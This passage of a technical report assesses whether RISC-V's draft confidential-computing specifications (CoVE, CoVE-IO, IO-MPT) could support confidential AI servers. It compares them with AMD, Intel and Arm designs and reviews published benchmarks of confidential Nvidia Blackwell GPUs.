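The host must also not be able to reprogram the confidential domain's IOMMU. The IOMMU's control registers have physical addresses, so the RDSM uses the MPTs to block the host from accessing them. According to *Summary of extensions for Supervisor Domain Access Protection*, IO-MPT also checks an IOMMU's own memory accesses, such as page table reads.

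IO-MPT separates domains, but not the tenants within a domain. All TVMs share the confidential domain, so only the IOMMU's page tables keep tenant A's accelerator out of tenant B's memory. A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services can weaken this protection. The feature lets a device request a translation, store it, and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally does not translate such requests again, so a malicious accelerator could put any physical address in them. IO-MPT would still protect the host's memory, but not tenant B's.

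RISC-V's IOMMU specification has an optional setting to prevent this. The IOMMU gives the device guest physical addresses instead of real ones and translates them at every access, so the device can reach only its own tenant's pages. The setting may not work with devices whose caches depend on the real addresses. It also forces transfers between two devices to go through the IOMMU instead of directly, which is poorly suited to a model spread over several accelerators. The specification's alternative is to authenticate the device and then trust it not to misuse the feature.

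All of this applies to PCIe devices. An accelerator on the same chip as the harts has no PCIe link to encrypt and would rely on bus filters such as IOPMP or those in CURE.

### The state of the draft

Sahita and colleagues cited version 0.2.0 of CoVE-IO in August 2025. The release notes for *CoVE-IO v0.3.0*, which is still a draft, list two changes that move work to the RDSM.

In the first change, the TSM now programs the link keys into the root port through a call that the RDSM handles. The draft therefore requires less of the chip's hardware root of trust, and it no longer has a separate procedure for registering root ports. The second change removes the call for registering an IOMMU and leaves the RDSM to assign IOMMUs to domains. That seems sensible, since the RDSM already controls the tables that check the IOMMU's accesses. Both changes should make CoVE-IO easier to build, though they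 add to the M-mode code that has to be free of bugs.

The new version also gives the host a record of how the TSM and the device set up their SPDM session. The host can use this record, for example, to send the regular messages that keep the session alive.

Implementations exist for only some of the parts:

- **IOMMU:** The QEMU emulator includes one that follows version 1.0 of the specification, according to QEMU's *RISC-V IOMMU support for RISC-V machines*. Real ones are also available. ERICI's *RISC-V Industrial Computers* reports that developers can buy eight-core chips with the hypervisor extension and an IOMMU in 2026.
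- **IO-MPT:** In 2024, Sahita and Patra had the harts' memory tables running in emulation, but not the check for devices.
- **CoVE-IO calls:** Ortiz described emulated prototypes of CoVE and CoVE-IO as work in progress in 2025.

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a physical device attached to a RISC-V TVM through CoVE-IO. Chips with an IOMMU are now on sale, but a complete system also needs IO-MPT, a root port that supports IDE, a hardware root of trust, and an accelerator that supports TDISP.

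### AMD, Intel and Arm

The other processor families use the same three protocols, so an accelerator built for one should need few changes for another. They differ mainly in where the TSM runs and in how far the software has come:

| Technology | Where the TSM runs | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | On a separate security processor | Link encryption in Linux 6.19; patches for locking and accepting devices in February 2026 |
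| Intel TDX Connect | In a protected mode of the main processor | Supported by Xeon 6 chips; Linux patches for link encryption in March 2026 |
| Arm CCA | In a protected mode of the main processor | Guest patches still a request for comments in April 2026 |
| RISC-V CoVE-IO | In the confidential domain, under deployment model 1 | Draft specification; emulated prototypes in progress in 2025 |

AMD's design checks devices without MPTs. SEV-TIO supplements SEV-SNP's reverse map table with a second table that records which guest each device belongs to. The hypervisor cannot write to this second table. The IOMMU looks up the device there and treats its request as coming from that guest. This does the same job as IO-MPT's classifier and checker, but it separates individual virtual machines, not just domains. That difference makes a misused translation feature a bigger worry on RISC-V, if AMD's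 check also covers requests that a device marks as translated.

In AMD's and Intel's systems, the TSM checks the device against its own security policies before the guest makes the final decision, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's GPU security. In Arm's patches, *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026), the host stores the certificates and reports, which can be long, and the guest checks them against hashes from Arm's trusted manager. The patches enable DMA only after this check succeeds, and they prevent an accepted device from using Linux's bounce buffers because those are in shared memory.

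Developers for all four families are working together on the shared Linux support. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases: encrypting the link, locking and accepting the device, opening private memory and control registers to direct use, and attesting the device. Linux 6.19 included the first phase and a driver for AMD, but only a skeleton of the code for assigning a device to a guest, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*.

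Link encryption alone does little for a tenant. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, the December 2025 request to merge this code, explains that an ordinary driver could install the keys just as well. The TSM is involved because it can later attest to the device at a confidential virtual machine's request. An earlier version of the shared patches, which LWN reproduces, named CoVE-IO among the technologies whose drivers could build on them, so a RISC-V driver would not have to be written from scratch.

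Intel's hardware is ahead of its software. Intel expected support in host operating systems later in 2025, but *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) was still proposing the link-encryption driver in March 2026 and called the target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". The series does not change KVM, so it could not by itself give a guest direct use of a device.

Finished hardware also has security problems. An advisory from Intel (2025) describes low-severity flaws in Xeon 6 chips with TDX Connect that might let an attacker gain privileges or read data. XCA's *Mior* (2026) is a software attack on SEV-SNP, the basis of SEV-TIO. It diverts the security processor's memory accesses to a device the attacker controls, and then lets a malicious hypervisor read and change guest memory.

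Confidential AI on x86 already works without direct assignment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a TDX virtual machine with several GPUs. Encryption protects data sent from the processor to the GPUs and between the GPUs, and a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's newer DGX Rubin NVL8 systems have Xeon 6 processors but still protect the path from processor to GPU with an encrypted bounce buffer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8*. A RISC-V server could in principle do the same before CoVE-IO is ready, but the accelerator's maker would have to supply a driver that runs its encryption and attestation protocols inside a TVM.

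## Fitness for large AI workloads

Tenants can already run large AI models on Intel and AMD servers with confidential GPUs, which exchange data with the virtual machine through encrypted bounce buffers. Recent measurements of these systems show what such a workload needs from its host and set the benchmark a RISC-V server would have to meet.

### What a large model needs from its host

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Take a model with one trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 TB in total. Its host has to provide:

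- Several accelerators. Nvidia's B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory and its B300 about 287 GB, so the weights alone fill at least six B200s or four B300s. Each request also needs space for its key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for the text so far.
- Protected links between the accelerators. The GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) that they process, and these results can reveal the tenant's data.
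- Protected main memory, often hundreds of gigabytes. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach and colleagues gave their virtual machine 100 GB to serve a model with only 8 billion weights.
- Fast loading, because the tenant waits for it at every start, change of model or recovery from a crash.
- Attestation of the processor, every accelerator and the links. A single compromised GPU could leak its share of the weights.
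- Drivers that support the accelerator's confidential mode on this kind of processor.

### Loading one trillion weights

At 50 GB/s, 1 TB takes 20 seconds to load, and at 4 GB/s it takes 250 seconds. Measured rates cover about the same range as these round numbers. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests on a B300, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid) reports tests on eight B200s, both using virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX.

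| Path from the virtual machine to one GPU | Measured rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| B300, confidential mode off | 55.48 GB/s | 18 s |
| B300, confidential mode on, one session | 11.26 GB/s | 89 s |
| B300, confidential mode on, best result with several processes | 34.18 GB/s | 29 s |
| B200, confidential mode off | 51.6 GB/s | 19 s |
| B200, confidential mode on, first figure | About 10 GB/s | 100 s |
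| B200, confidential mode on, second figure | 3.5 GB/s | 286 s |

Asad and Grunseid give both confidential rates for the B200 without explaining the difference. They trace the slowdown to encryption on the CPU, which uses only about one core at a time for each GPU. One core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads to the same session slowed loading, and the rate fell to 5.4 GB/s with 16 threads. Yin and Wang increased the speed by opening several sessions with the GPU.

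The loading software can affect loading time more than the link does. On Yin and Wang's B300, a 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load with the default loader, 57 seconds with eight threads, and 36 seconds with a faster loader. The best version opened eight encrypted sessions in advance and used them in parallel, which cut the time to 8.4 seconds. If loading time scaled with model size, the trillion-weight model would take 76 minutes with the default loader and a little over two minutes with the best one. All these runs used confidential mode, so they show how poorly the default software suits that mode, but not how much the mode itself slows loading.

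Several GPUs can also load data at once. Eight GPUs each receiving 125 GB at 10 GB/s would finish in 12.5 seconds. Neither team reports such a test. Storage might well be the bottleneck, because a single solid-state drive on a four-lane PCIe 5.0 link delivers at most about 15 GB/s and so takes over a minute to read 1 TB.

### The cost of confidential inference and training

Published figures for the overhead range from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds of the throughput:

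| Workload | GPUs | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, batches of 1 to 64 requests (*EnclaveX*) | One H200 | 63% for the smallest batch, 35% for the largest |
| 8-billion-weight model, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 34% to 39% |
| 72-billion-weight model, modified software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% across ten mixes of input and output length |
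| 229-billion-weight model, answers of 2,048 tokens (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| The same model, answers of 256 tokens (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 14% |
| Four models at full load, default settings (Yin and Wang) | One B300 | 13% to 28% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | Each step takes 11% to 13% longer |

GPUs in confidential mode compute at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's test, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal rate. The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. On the B200, sending one command takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of a language model by sending about 181 commands. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded all the commands and sent them as one unit,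 the difference shrank to 4%.

A second loss comes from copying results from the GPU back to the processor. Inference software normally does this while the GPU computes the next results, but in confidential mode the program can't continue until each copy finishes, so the GPU has to wait. On the B300, this meant that a standard optimisation reduced throughput. When Yin and Wang turned it off with one setting, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 outside confidential mode.

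The high figures in *EnclaveX* probably have the same causes, since a small model with few requests gives the GPU little work between copies. In training, by contrast, most of the overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid trained a model with faster 8-bit arithmetic, computation time fell but communication time did not, so the overhead rose to 24%.

Both Blackwell papers come from confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. But the two teams used different machines and attribute the slowdown to the same mechanism, so their general findings are credible. A tenant who tunes the software can expect to lose a few percent of performance on long answers, while installing the standard software may mean losing a third.

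### Several GPUs and several servers

Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs within a server. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a tenant on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, could use several confidential GPUs only in a mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, which in the B200 tests reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic between them. When Asad and Grunseid ran their 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of eight, the loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput.

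A B300 server can divide its eight GPUs among tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two tenants at the same time with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own pair. Inside one tenant, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the rate of a single session between the virtual machine and a GPU.

The provider's software programs the switches that connect the GPUs, and attestation gives the tenant no evidence about that software or the routes it sets. Attesting the rest is quick. Schambach and colleagues needed 1.16 seconds to check one processor and one H200, though they skipped a few checks that their verification software did not yet support.

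A model that spans several servers is harder to run. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its host processor, over the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU, passing through encrypted bounce buffers along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead. Direct assignment under TDISP would remove these extra steps, but in October 2026 *CVM-Store* (2026) still described the protocol as not widely available commercially.

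### Known weaknesses of the benchmark

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct how Nvidia's confidential mode works by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100. They found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable. A hostile host could change the queue's pointers to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers reveals their size, and the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected. The team reported all of these findings to Nvidia.

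Gu and colleagues were least certain about the most valuable data, the weights and prompts. CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPU programs, transfers this data using closed-source code, so they could only infer how CUDA protects it.

GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted, and a firewall blocks the host from accessing them. An attacker would have to open the chip package to probe that memory, which Nvidia's threat model excludes. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to probe the memory, because the virtual machine holds the keys and controls the GPU. Researchers have published a series of attacks on both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

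Hardware isolation also does not protect a tenant from every administrator. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their design therefore gives the decryption keys only to an application whose hash it has checked.

### Which specifications RISC-V has ratified

In August 2026, RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* contained a server platform and an IOMMU but none of the three specifications written for confidential virtual machines:

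| Specification | Role in a confidential AI server | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor extension | Runs virtual machines | Ratified November 2021 |
| Advanced Interrupt Architecture | Delivers interrupts to them | Ratified June 2023 |
| Vector cryptography | Speeds up encryption on the processor | Ratified September 2023 |
| IOMMU | Restricts DMA | Ratified; current version from February 2026 |
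| Server Platform | Tells operating systems what hardware to expect | Ratified May 2026 |
| Supervisor domains, with memory protection tables | Separate the host from confidential memory | Draft |
| CoVE | Creates and runs confidential virtual machines | Draft |
| CoVE-IO | Assigns devices to them | Draft |

RISC-V International did not require memory protection tables in its new server platform standard because their specification was still a draft. A server can therefore comply with the standard without them.

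Supervisor domains are the most likely of the three drafts to advance soon, since their target was the third quarter of 2026. That target was tight because, after a specification freezes, RISC-V International holds a 30-day public review, and then its technical committee and board must each approve the result. The server platform froze on 5 February, according to RISC-V International, and was ratified about three months later. At that pace, supervisor domains would have had to freeze by the end of June to meet the target. In late July, Pathak's firmware patches were still a request for comments.

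Ratification would not by itself give anyone a machine, because most server designs take years to reach the market.

### Server chips and protected memory

In August 2026, SiFive presented the BigSky development server, which has 32 SiFive P870 cores and 256 GB of memory (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). The cores run at 2 GHz and follow RVA23, a standard feature set that includes the hypervisor extension. ServerNews' *SiFive представила первый RISC-V-сервер BigSky SF-2U870* (2026) lists two isolation features, an IOMMU and WorldGuard. WorldGuard uses fixed worlds, which are better suited to cars than to cloud computing.

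In October, the Chinese company SpacemiT announced the Vital Stone V100, which it recommends for AI training and inference, among other uses. The chip has 46 cores and eight channels of DDR5 memory, and a server can hold two of the chips, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). NextSilicon is developing server processors for AI and scientific computing but does not plan volume production until the first quarter of 2028, according to ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026).

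No company appears to have announced a server-class RISC-V chip with memory protection tables or encrypted main memory. A provider could still isolate a large virtual machine with PMP, as ACE does, by reserving most of the memory for confidential use at boot. This fixed division would be acceptable on a server that runs only one model. But without encryption, staff with a bus probe could read the model's weights, whereas Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the virtual machine's memory.

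### Encryption speed, attestation and drivers

The host processor has to encrypt everything it sends to today's confidential GPUs. When Yin and Wang disabled the main instructions for AES encryption on an Intel machine, the combined transfer rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. RISC-V's vector cryptography extension provides comparable instructions, and BigSky's cores have it. The encryption speed of those cores would determine how long a RISC-V host takes to load a model, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it with a GPU.

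Attestation poses fewer problems in principle. The GPU signs its own report, and a program in the virtual machine checks it against reference hashes from Nvidia. This process doesn't depend on the processor's instruction set. The tenant would check CoVE's evidence for the host and Nvidia's evidence for each GPU, though the gap around the switches would remain. The difficulty is that the RISC-V chip needs a hardware root of trust, which the board in the ACE tests lacked.

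Drivers are the largest obstacle. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that it was bringing CUDA to RISC-V so that a RISC-V processor could host its GPUs. It gave no date and said that progress depended on suitable data-centre processors becoming available, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025). In an undated interview with RISC-V International, Nvidia's Sijstermans asked for a server-class RVA23 processor on a board with PCIe slots, because the team had to develop on virtual hardware.

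A year later, that board exists. *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers* (Li, 2026) names CUDA and Nvidia links among BigSky's attractions. *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports that Nvidia used the conference to list what a RISC-V processor needs to support CUDA and NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its GPUs.

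Using an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode with a RISC-V host would take more than ordinary CUDA support. Gu and colleagues explain that this mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the processor, such as one under TDX or SEV. Nvidia would have to adapt the driver to a RISC-V version of such a machine and test the combination. Compatibility can be a problem even on established platforms. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver, and warns that one firmware version can make a GPU drop off the bus in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. Nvidia does not appear to have announced confidential mode for any RISC-V host.

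### The optimists' case

RISC-V may not need all the missing specifications to support confidential GPUs. Today's confidential GPUs work without direct assignment, so a RISC-V server would need only a confidential virtual machine and a suitable driver from Nvidia, and CoVE-IO could come later. ACE has run such virtual machines on a commercial board, and Cui and He have announced a CoVE demonstration on a real chip.

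The GPU also does nearly all the computing, and its speed doesn't depend on the host processor. A slower host processor might lengthen loading and add some delay per token, but the fixes found by Yin and Wang and by Asad and Grunseid are changes to inference software, and most should also work on another processor.

RISC-V's open instruction set lets accelerator makers design a host processor to fit their accelerator, without waiting for Intel or AMD. NextSilicon first designed its RISC-V core as a host for its own AI accelerators. A company that designs both the host and the accelerator could build isolation into both. Nvidia uses RISC-V microcontrollers to start its GPUs securely, manage their keys and sign their attestation reports.

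The specifications allow a gradual start, since the framework Sahita and colleagues describe can begin with two domains, one secure and one not, and grow to many. Outsiders can also inspect the resulting design, whereas Gu and colleagues had to infer much of Nvidia's. This openness is a serious advantage for a workload worth billions or one that a government wants to verify.

### The sceptics' case

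No part on the optimists' list is useful until all of them are available. A tenant needs a chip with the right isolation, firmware for that chip, Linux support, a root of trust and a GPU driver, all tested together. The supervisor-domain specification is years behind its original schedule, and Nvidia has little reason to hurry to support a platform with almost no customers.

The openness also does not extend to the GPU. Once the weights cross PCIe, their security depends on Nvidia's closed firmware and CUDA driver, which the tenant has to trust on any host. An open monitor of 8,000 lines therefore improves only one part of the TCB.

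Sceptics can also argue that the shorter list of known attacks on RISC-V confidential virtual machines is no evidence that they are safer. The list for TDX and SEV-SNP is long because researchers have studied those systems for years on machines they could buy, while few have had a RISC-V confidential virtual machine to attack. The first buyers would therefore be exposed to any flaws that researchers have not yet found.

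With tuned software, the performance overhead of confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs has already fallen to a few percent, so RISC-V has little room to offer a speed advantage.

The sceptics are right about the next two or three years, mainly because of the drivers and the chips. Their point about closed accelerators is also strong, but it applies to Nvidia's GPUs in particular, and it would be much weaker if a company published the designs of both an accelerator and its host. The RISC-V designs themselves don't rule out a confidential AI server.

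### Four uses, from keys to clusters

Using a RISC-V enclave to hold keys and other small secrets is feasible now. A PMP-based enclave needs only a few registers and little memory for this, and its speed hardly matters. In *EnclaveX*, a separate service in its own TEE checks the evidence from the processor, the GPU and the application before it releases the keys to a model. That service needs no accelerator, so a small RISC-V machine could run it for GPUs attached to Intel or AMD hosts. The owner would have to choose a chip with a root of trust and a DMA filter, restrict physical access to the hardware, and maintain the software. This is reasonable for a machine in the owner's own building, but the lack of memory encryption is a serious defect in a rented data centre.

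Inference on the processor alone is feasible but slow. To produce one token for one user, the processor has to read every weight that the token uses. Eight channels of DDR5-5600 memory deliver at most 358 GB/s, so a model that uses all of its 70 billion one-byte weights for each token would produce at most five tokens per second. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. The 229-billion-weight model in the B200 tests uses 6 billion, so the same memory could in theory support about 60 tokens per second. At one byte per weight, that model would fit into BigSky's 256 GB but leave very little for anything else, and the trillion-weight model would not fit.

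Isolation should add little further slowdown, judging by the small losses ACE and Coffer showed in computation. But the test boards had 16 GB of memory, and there seem to be no measurements of a large language model inside a RISC-V enclave or confidential virtual machine. An organisation that serves a small model to a few users on its own premises could experiment with this today. A public cloud service would first need memory encryption and better protection against cache attacks.

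No available RISC-V product can host even one confidential accelerator. The shortest route is a server like BigSky with a PMP-based monitor, a root of trust and an Nvidia driver that supports confidential mode on RISC-V. Only Nvidia can supply the driver. A company using a different accelerator could write its own encryption protocol or wait for CoVE-IO. A prototype seems plausible within a year or two of Nvidia deciding to support confidential mode on RISC-V. A product that a bank or hospital could rent would take longer, because it would also need memory encryption and a record of outside testing.

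RISC-V systems are furthest from hosting many accelerators, which the trillion-weight model requires. The GPUs could encrypt their own NVLink traffic, so a RISC-V host would not have to protect those links. It would still need enough PCIe lanes and encryption speed for eight GPUs, protection tables or a fixed memory reservation for a very large virtual machine, and attestation evidence for every device. Even the Intel and AMD systems do not attest the switches or support direct transfers between servers. A tenant who wants to run a large model confidentially in 2026 has to choose one of those systems and accept its closed parts.
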